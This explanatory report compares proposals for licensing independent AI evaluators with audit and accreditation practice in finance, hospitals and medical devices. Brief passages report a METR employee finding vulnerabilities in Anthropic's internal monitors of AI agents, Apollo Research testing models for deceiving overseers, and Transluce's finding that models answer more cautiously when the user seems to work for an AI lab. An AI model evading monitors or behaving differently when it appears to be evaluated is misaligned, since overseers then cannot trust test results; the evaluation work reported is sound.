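# Licensed independent evaluators for AI systems: what access, standards, certification and legal protection could be borrowed from other audited industries

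## What outside evaluators of AI systems do and what they are allowed to see

An independent evaluator of artificial intelligence is a person or organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's systems or checks its safety practices. Most of the work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Statutes define "frontier developer" more narrowly, usually by computing power. The occupation is young. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the older evaluators, and the earliest evaluation listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is from March 2023.

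Accountants who examine a bank's books see confidential material under a licence, with duties of secrecy and a supervisor over them. AI evaluators mostly see it because a company has invited them in. Several people now want to close that gap. In January 2026 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, called for an accreditation programme for AI auditors and a body to supervise them. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify that it had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed in October, and in it the company recalled that signatories of a White House accord on superintelligence had pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Practice lags behind these plans. There is still no standard for what a rigorous audit of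 an AI company involves, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

### What evaluators test

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks that an outsider might examine into four groups: deliberate misuse of a system, for instance in a cyberattack; unintended behaviour; theft of data or models, or tampering with them; and social effects such as addiction to AI. The asset a developer most needs to protect from theft is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

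Much of METR's work measures dangerous abilities, especially how much a model can do without human help. Other evaluators study how models behave. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab, Krywko reported. The effects were small on average, but they complicate every other kind of test, because a model that changes its answers for an evaluator may behave differently with the public.

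Evaluators test safeguards by attacking them. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside the company. METR announced in March 2026 that the employee had found several new vulnerabilities.

Evaluators also check a company's own reasoning. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports in which it argues how dangerous its models are. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

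Evaluations and audits are different, though people often call both auditing. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An audit is a structured, independent check of a company's claims or conduct against stated criteria, and it ends in a signed conclusion. Measuring whether a model can break into a computer network is an evaluation. If an outsider checks whether the company (the auditee) ran that measurement before release, as its own policy required, and signs a statement of what they found, that is an audit. The independent conclusion of a good audit gives assurance, which is justified confidence for people who cannot check for themselves.

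METR has been wary of the word "audit", and wrote in an early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is still premature. She argues that companies do not make the structured, standard safety claims that an auditor could find true or false, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. If she is right, most of what outsiders do today is evaluation, or expert review of a company's argument, and audits in the strict sense will not be possible until there are criteria to audit against.

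### Licence, registration, certification and accreditation

People debating an AI auditing profession also confuse four kinds of official approval: licences, registration, certification and accreditation. A licence is legal permission to practise. In many places an electrician needs one to wire a house, and she gets it by proving her competence and can lose it for misconduct. Registration may require less. It puts her name on an official list without her having to prove her competence, though the law may still forbid anyone who is not on the list to do the work. Certification is a recognised body's statement that a product, person or organisation meets a standard, and the fuse box she installs has one. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation, such as the laboratory that certified the fuse box, is competent to certify or audit others.

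Calling a scheme accreditation, licensing or registration only partly describes how it works. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for AI auditors, with tiers of certification and a supervisory body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would be a mark of quality if auditors who lost accreditation could still sell audits, and in effect a licence if the law barred them from doing so. The public could learn who the auditors are from a register with no test of competence, but not much about whether they are any good.

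### Who the evaluators are, and on whose terms they work

According to its website, METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. In October 2026, Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Governments also do some testing, through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

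Without a developer's consent, an evaluator usually has only black-box access, which means sending inputs to a system and reading its outputs. Deep access, to model internals, training records, logs, internal documents and staff, has to come from the company. METR's list of its model evaluations reflects this dependence. Of the fifteen it lists between March 2023 and September 2026, METR marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese families whose weights anyone can download.

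Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that developers that grant deeper access typically do so through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They placed the best current practice at AAL-1, the lowest of four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides.

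METR prints a short statement of terms at the top of its reports, and these terms varied considerably in 2026. For the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning those models write before answering. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Sixteen days later, METR published two more documents about Anthropic. For these, Anthropic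 could redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

So a reader who wants to know how far to trust an outside evaluation has to look up the terms of that engagement, not just the evaluator's name.

Evaluators take on confidentiality obligations in return for access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. For the most restricted information, researchers refer to unreleased models only by codename.

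### METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of the two November documents, addressed whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. The second question matters because AI that helps build better AI could make the acceleration compound.

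METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to its review of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, headcount and the use of AI. They also read a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

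METR's access was generous by the standards of the field, but limited. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but announced the arrangement only on 15 October, nine weeks after the assessment began. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

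METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This conclusion rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

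Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Even the lowest estimate is above 1, so the evidence that progress sped up looks stronger than the evidence that it doubled. The scores measure performance on well-specified tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

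METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the trend. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

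Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

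METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is a clear case of a company influencing the scope of its own evaluation. It matters more than the redactions for anyone hoping that evaluators could verify a promised slowdown, because such a promise would partly concern how a company uses its computing power.

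### Why outsiders need confidential material

The same engagement shows what the public misses when it has only a company's own account. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the confidential version METR read was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

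The public sentence contained nothing false, but METR judged that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration. In the companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could compare the public wording with the internal figures only because Anthropic had let it see them.

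Companies have lawful reasons to keep such material private. Anthropic points out that some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In this case, evaluators needed much of what the company had reason to withhold, because much of the evidence on whether AI research has sped up also shows how to speed it up. Other industries handle similar conflicts by showing the material to a few trusted outsiders, who publish a conclusion and keep the rest confidential. Whether that would work for AI depends on four disputed questions.

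The first is access, meaning how much an evaluator has to see and whether a conclusion can persuade anyone when the evidence stays hidden. Independence is difficult even for METR, which charges nothing, because it needs companies to let it in and has acknowledged that criticising redactions could jeopardise its future access. Competence is in dispute because a licensing exam presupposes agreed methods, and METR's own team did not fully agree about what its evidence showed. Legal protection concerns both evaluators who anger a company and those who wrongly reassure the public. Brundage and colleagues favour a safe harbour, a promise in law or contract not to punish good-faith testing within set rules, as long as careless auditors remain liable.

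## How licensed auditors work in finance

A company that lists its shares in the United States must have an outside accounting firm audit its annual accounts. The accountants see the company's bank balances, contracts, payroll and unannounced deals, while investors see the accounts and a report of a few pages on whether those accounts are fair. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002, checks the accountants. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to supervise AI auditors.

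### From licence to appointment

In the United States, individual states license auditors as certified public accountants. The usual route to a licence has been 150 semester hours of university study (about five years), a four-part national examination and a year of supervised experience. Many states have recently added a route with less study and a second year of experience. The state board of accountancy can revoke a licence for misconduct. Juniors who have not yet qualified do much of the routine work in an audit, but a licensed partner leads the audit and is responsible for it.

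An audit firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a listed company, even if its auditors are individually licensed. The PCAOB asks about the firm's clients, fees and disciplinary history but doesn't require an exam, as licensing does for individuals. The authorities can revoke an individual's licence or a firm's registration.

Before 2002, managers often hired the auditor who would check their accounts. Now the audit committee, made up of directors who hold no executive post at the company, chooses the firm, agrees the fee and handles disputes between the auditor and management. Shareholders usually vote on the committee's choice. The company still pays the auditor, and researchers have run experiments on how this affects the auditor's judgement.

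### How large an error matters

Suppose a company makes industrial pumps and expects a pre-tax profit of $200 million. Its auditors can't check every transaction behind that figure, so they first set a materiality threshold, the size at which an error would matter to someone relying on the accounts. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly changed the total mix of information available.

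The PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires the auditor to express materiality as an amount of money. A common starting point is 5% of profit, which is $10 million for a company with a profit of $200 million. The auditor also sets a smaller limit for individual accounts, called the tolerable misstatement, because small errors can add up and the audit will miss some of them. For this company, it might be $7 million.

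Much of the checking relies on sampling, which the PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as testing fewer than all the items in an account to judge the whole. Say customers owe the pump maker $100 million across thousands of invoices. The auditor picks invoices worth $5 million and writes to the customers to confirm them. The replies show that the company has overstated these invoices by $150,000, or 3%. If the rest are overstated at the same rate, the error in the whole account is about $3 million, well below the $7 million limit. Because samples can mislead, an auditor whose estimate was closer to the limit would test more invoices.

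Elsewhere the team finds that the company has overvalued its stock of pumps by $5 million and set aside $4 million too little for warranty repairs. Each of the three errors is below $7 million, but they all inflate profit, and their $12 million total exceeds the $10 million that the auditor judged material. If the company corrects the stock figure, $7 million of error remains and the auditor can probably accept the accounts.

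In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, warned against relying on percentages alone to judge whether an error matters. They described a company whose errors overstated its net income by 4%, or two cents a share. Management and the auditor had let the errors stand because no item was wrong by more than 5%. The staff rejected that reasoning. On those figures, the company earned about 50 cents a share but reported about 52, so if analysts had forecast 51 cents, the errors would have made a missed forecast look like a beaten one. A small error can also matter because it turns a loss into a profit, raises managers' bonuses or hides something illegal.

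Financial auditors can measure errors in money, add them up and compare the total with a limit. Nobody has a common unit for errors in a claim like Anthropic's that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe, so an AI auditor would need another way to decide how wrong the claim could be before it mattered.

### The file and the opinion

During an audit, auditors keep a file of working papers that records what they tested, what they found and how they reached their conclusions. The firm must keep this file for at least seven years, in enough detail to support the opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* traces this requirement to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Firms used to have up to 45 days after an audit to assemble the final file, but the board cut this to 14 days in amendments published in the Federal Register (2024). After the deadline a firm may add papers, with a note of who added them and why,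 but may not remove any.

The auditor's opinion takes one of four forms. In an unqualified opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair "in all material respects" under the accounting rules. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers the other three. In a qualified opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair except for a particular problem, and in an adverse opinion, that they are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion.

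If the pump maker refused to correct the $12 million of errors, its auditor would have to issue a qualified or an adverse opinion, depending on how badly the errors distorted the accounts as a whole. If the problem was missing evidence, such as audited accounts the auditor could not obtain for a foreign business in which the pump maker held a stake, the opinion would be qualified or, if the gap was serious enough, a disclaimer. Under the standard, an auditor may write "except for" but not "subject to", which is not forceful enough.

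A client that significantly restricts the audit should ordinarily expect a disclaimer. This is a serious threat because the SEC generally refuses accounts that come with a disclaimer or an adverse opinion, and most that come with a qualified opinion. A company that cannot file acceptable accounts may lose its stock-exchange listing. METR could not make a comparable threat when Anthropic dropped the question of computing power from its review.

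### Why companies open their books

In Britain, *Companies Act 2006, Section 499* (2006) gives an auditor the right to see a company's books and accounts at any time and to demand explanations from its officers and employees, among others. The right extends to the company's British subsidiaries and to people who have since left. It does not cover legally privileged material, such as a lawyer's confidential advice.

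Section 501 of the Act sets the penalties for breaching an auditor's right to information. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads the auditor on a material point faces up to two years in prison. Failing to answer the auditor without delay is also an offence, punishable by a fine, unless providing the information was not reasonably practicable. Auditors can also ask a court to enforce their rights.

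These penalties have had less effect than one might expect. In 2011 a $1.7 billion fraud came to light at Olympus, the Japanese camera maker, which had hidden losses for 13 years. A director of its British subsidiary, Gyrus, had given misleading documents to the subsidiary's auditor. British prosecutors could not extradite the directors from Japan, so they charged Olympus and Gyrus instead. According to Osborne Clarke's *Business crime* (2016), the courts held that section 501 covers only the people and bodies listed in section 499, and that list does not include the audited company. Prosecutors dropped the charges in November 2015.

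*Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, a 2021 opinion piece on the website of ICAEW, an English accountancy institute, described successful enforcement of these sections as practically dead. It blamed the light penalties and a provision that prevents prosecutors from using people's answers to an auditor against them. The second complaint seems overstated, because the provision makes an exception for prosecutions under section 501. But if enforcement is as rare as the piece claims, the threat of prison cannot be the main reason companies cooperate.

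The auditor's report probably matters more, because auditors who have not obtained all the information they need must say so in it, according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006). American auditors have no general right to information like the one in section 499. They rely on their contract with the company and the threat of disclaiming an opinion, backed by an SEC rule that forbids directors and officers to mislead them.

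Companies also open their books because accountants must keep what they learn confidential. Under the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a member in public practice may not disclose confidential client information without the client's specific consent. Accountants may still obey a subpoena or other legal requirement, show their files to authorised reviewers who check the quality of their work, bring complaints to disciplinary bodies, and answer those bodies' questions. Confidentiality does not excuse an auditor who signs off accounts that break the accounting rules, and in some cases the law requires auditors to report wrongdoing.

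The public never sees the working papers, but American audit reports now describe "critical audit matters", the points on which the auditor found judgement hardest. The report on the pump maker might explain why its warranty costs were difficult to estimate and how the team tested them. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* does not require auditors to include anything in these descriptions that the company has not published, unless they cannot explain the matter without it.

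Investors have to take the auditor's conclusion on trust, much like readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In finance, however, a public inspector can open the auditor's file. Until 2002, other accounting firms carried out the regular inspections of large American accounting firms.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy trading company, inflated its profits and hid its debts, largely through partnerships that it kept out of its accounts. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had given Enron clean opinions year after year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen would have lost both fees if a partner had driven Enron away by challenging its accounts.

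Andersen's staff did find errors in Enron's 1997 accounts and proposed corrections worth $51 million. Enron, which reported net income of $105 million that year, refused to make them, and Andersen let the matter go as immaterial. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later told Congress that the team had compared the errors with "normalised" earnings, which leave out unusual charges. On that basis they came to less than 8%. Managers who find an error above 5% of earnings still often call it immaterial on similar grounds, arguing that earnings that year were unusually low.

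In autumn 2001, as the SEC began asking questions, Andersen employees shredded and deleted large numbers of documents about Enron. Deloitte, another of the big firms, still gave Andersen's quality controls a clean review in January 2002. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice that June, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

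Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed billions of dollars of false accounting. The Act bars accounting firms from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial computer systems. They may still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee approves. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand the work to other partners after five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely.

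The Act also requires a cooling-off period. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or chief accounting officer worked for the firm on that company's audit within the previous year. This modest rule would not have applied to Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who had left Andersen a decade before the collapse. Other parts of the Act responded more directly to Andersen's conduct. The Act made destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and it gave the PCAOB responsibility for inspecting audit firms.

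### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Inspectors pick some of the firm's audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. The firm has 30 days to challenge the draft report, and may ask the SEC to review the final findings. The board must publish a report on every inspection, but it keeps criticisms of the firm's internal quality controls confidential if the firm deals with them within a year.

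Part I.A of each PCAOB inspection report lists the audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence. The latest reports on the six largest firms came out on 13 August 2026 and cover inspections in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) compares them with the two previous years.

| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
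|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 64 | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 64 | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 64 | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 29 | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The Big Four, the first four firms in the table, audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. Their combined rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Across all firms, inspectors found problems in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). The board also inspects audits of brokerage firms, which had a failure rate of 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

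A Part I.A deficiency means that the auditor expressed more confidence than its work justified, not that the accounts were wrong. The pump maker's stock figure might be accurate even if nobody from the audit team had counted the pumps. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* makes this point and adds that the results may not represent a firm's audits overall. The center belongs to the audit profession and has an interest in saying so, but it is right. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so 8% is not an estimate of how many Big Four audits have such deficiencies.

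Inspectors mainly check whether auditors did the work needed to support their opinions, so a clean inspection does not show that the auditor caught every error. The check is still useful because an unsupported opinion does no visible harm when the accounts are accurate, and nobody outside the firm would learn of it unless inspectors read the files.

It is harder to tell whether the fall to 8% means audits improved, because the board was also changing. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which appoints the board and controls its budget, has since replaced all but one board member and required the board to cut staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Law360's *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries*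 reports a 9.4% budget cut for 2026.

In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping some of its quality-control rules, including one that would have required the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved amendments to the quality-control standard on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). In August the board planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its plan for 2026 to 2030 includes an overhaul of inspections, and it has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed SEC approval in late November (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

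The CLS Blue Sky Blog post argued that the latest results look implausibly good. If the Big Four had kept improving at their earlier pace, their combined rate in 2025 would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year. The post put the odds that chance explains the drop from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. Luck is therefore unlikely, but the calculation can't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient or the choice of audits to inspect changed.

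Ernst & Young credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The improvement at BDO and Grant Thornton could reflect either better audits or less rigorous inspections, but inspectors still faulted a third of those firms' audits, so they had not stopped looking for problems. The timing of the reports is odd, because the board dated all four Big Four reports the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026. The post suggested that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but acknowledged that this was speculation.

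Investors cannot answer the question because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the drafts and the firms' objections confidential. A company's audit committee can ask its auditor for them, and the auditor is allowed to share them.

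## How outside reviewers work in healthcare and aviation

Reviewers in hospitals, medical-device firms and aircraft factories check whether something is likely to hurt people, which is closer to an AI evaluator's work than an accountant's check of what a company says about its money. Governments rely on private reviewers in these fields largely because they lack the inspectors and engineers to do all the reviews themselves.

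### Hospital accreditation

Medicare, the public insurance scheme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. A hospital can ask a state agency to inspect it for free or pay a government-approved private accreditor to do so. If the hospital passes the accreditor's inspection, known as a survey, the accreditor recommends it to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. CMS can then "deem" the hospital to have met the conditions.

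About three-quarters of hospitals pay an accreditor to inspect them. One reason is that state agencies inspect in order of priority, so a new hospital may wait a long time, according to the Louisiana Department of Health's *Hospital (Accrediting Organizations)*. Advisory Board (2018) put the fee of the largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, at about $18,000 per inspection in 2015.

The Joint Commission, which associations of doctors and hospitals founded in 1951, has more than 80% of the market. Its hospital programme had a special legal status until 2008, when Congress gave it the same status as its competitors (CMS, 2015). It now needs CMS's approval, which CMS (2025) renewed until July 2030. Before approving an accreditor, CMS compares its standards with Medicare's and reviews its survey methods, surveyors' qualifications and finances. CMS can withdraw an approval early. Otherwise,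 it lasts up to six years, according to CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), which contains new rules for accreditors.

Joint Commission surveyors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months. They watch staff at work, inspect the building and read patients' records, under a contract that binds the accreditor to federal privacy rules. CMS requires unannounced visits because a hospital that expects one can paint the walls, clear the corridors, cancel staff leave and tidy up its records. The new rules taking effect in June 2027 also require accreditors to time their visits so that hospitals cannot predict them, according to CHAP's *CMS Posts AO Oversight Final Rule with Comment*.

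The public learns whether a hospital is accredited but rarely what the surveyors found. Federal law bars CMS from publishing most accreditors' survey reports unless it takes enforcement action, although anyone can read the results of a state survey. CMS proposed in 2017 to make accreditors publish their reports, then dropped the proposal because of that law.

CMS has checked accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's survey. The inspectors look for serious deficiencies, which substantially limit a hospital's ability to give adequate care or endanger patients. If they find one that the accreditor did not report, the survey counts as a miss. In fiscal year 2019, accreditors missed at least one serious deficiency in 42% of the hospital surveys that CMS checked, compared with 8% of those for home health agencies.

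One missed serious problem is enough for a hospital to count toward the 42%, and a hospital can change in two months, so the figure doesn't mean that accreditors overlook 42% of serious problems. It is still a poor result for a system that treats the two kinds of inspection as interchangeable. CMS suspended the repeat inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic and had not resumed them by June 2026. It has been testing joint visits instead, in which state inspectors accompany the accreditor's team and judge its work. Joint visits spare the hospital a second inspection, but the accreditor's surveyors know they are being watched.

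Some accreditors also sell advice to the hospitals they accredit, including mock surveys. When CMS asked in 2018 whether this was a conflict of interest, the 128 comments split about evenly, with accreditors and their consulting clients mostly seeing no problem. Critics thought an accreditor might overlook a client's faults to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate them to sell more advice. In 2024 CMS proposed to ban consulting before a hospital's first survey, in the 12 months before a repeat survey and in response to a complaint. Congress had imposed broader limits on financial auditors in 2002. In its summary, *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), the accreditor ACHC predicted very little impact on the organisations it accredits.

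### Whether accreditation helps patients

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. It used Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions for 15 common illnesses and six operations, and adjusted for patients' age, sex, other illnesses and eligibility for benefits, and for each hospital's size, location, ownership and teaching role.

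| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, illnesses | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 (−0.8 to −0.1) | 0.03 |
| Death, operations | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) | 0.99 |
| Readmission, illnesses | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.4) | under 0.001 |
| Readmission, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.6) | 0.75 |

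The P value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no difference. Researchers often accept anything below 0.05, but making four comparisons raises the odds that at least one will fall below that by chance, so Lam and her colleagues divided the threshold by four, to 0.0125. The lower death rate for illnesses did not meet this stricter threshold. Patients rated accredited hospitals slightly worse, at 3.2 stars against 3.4, and hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did not have lower death or readmission rates than those accredited by other organizations.

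Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that the two groups of hospitals were too different to compare. The Joint Commission had accredited 216 major teaching hospitals, and state agencies had inspected none. For hospitals with 400 or more beds, the counts were 403 and four. Large hospitals get the sickest patients, and billing records do not show how sick a patient was on arrival. Pellegrini was writing in the bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, one of the Joint Commission's founders, but the objection is a good one because statistical adjustment works badly when one group has almost no large hospitals.

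Pellegrini also calculated that the differences in the table, applied to more than 3 million patients, amounted to 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions at accredited hospitals. The arithmetic is right, but if the hospitals are too different to compare, as he also argues, nobody can credit accreditation with saving those lives. The study also had no group of hospitals without inspections, so it offers evidence on whether private inspectors do better than public ones, but not on whether inspection works at all.

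*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) provides better evidence on that. The study compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during a surprise Joint Commission survey with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Because it compared each hospital with itself, differences in size and wealth mattered much less. During survey weeks 7.03% of patients died within 30 days, against 7.21% in the other weeks. In major teaching hospitals the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%, then rose again after the surveyors left.

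Hospital staff seem to do something differently under observation that keeps a few more patients alive, then stop when the observation ends. This suggests that inspections can improve care, but that an occasional inspection may not show what happens in an ordinary week. AI evaluators have a similar problem if models act differently when tested.

The wider research on hospital accreditation is mixed. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, covered 24 studies of patient outcomes; 15 found a benefit and five found none. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and a possible rise in hospital deaths that the researchers could not explain.

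### Private reviewers of medical devices

Many moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a file in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Since 1996, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let manufacturers of some low- and moderate-risk devices take this file to a private reviewer first. The manufacturer pays the reviewer and pays no fee to the FDA. The reviewer applies the FDA's criteria, asks the manufacturer for anything missing, and sends the FDA the whole file with a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to decide.

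The FDA admits reviewers for three years at a time and can suspend or remove them after a hearing. According to the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program and Third Party Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)* (2024), a reviewer may not make or sell devices or have financial ties to a company that does, and it should not assign a file to anyone who worked for the manufacturer in the past year. Reviewers break the law if they disclose a manufacturer's trade secrets without written consent, take a bribe or send the FDA a misleading report.

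The FDA also expects reviewers to watch for manufacturers that send the same file to several reviewers in search of a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent AI companies from shopping for auditors this way. If a manufacturer accounts for a large share of a reviewer's income, the FDA will consider limiting that manufacturer's choice of reviewers.

According to the FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026), work had finished on 233 of the files that private reviewers accepted between October 2022 and March 2026. The reviewers recommended clearance for all 233. The FDA cleared 203 and refused nine, and most of the other 21 were withdrawn. Lax reviewing could explain the unanimous recommendations, but so could reviewers sending weak files back for more work until they pass, or manufacturers abandoning hopeless ones before any recommendation.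 The nine refusals are stronger evidence of lax reviewing, because in those cases a paid reviewer had recommended a device that the FDA would not clear.

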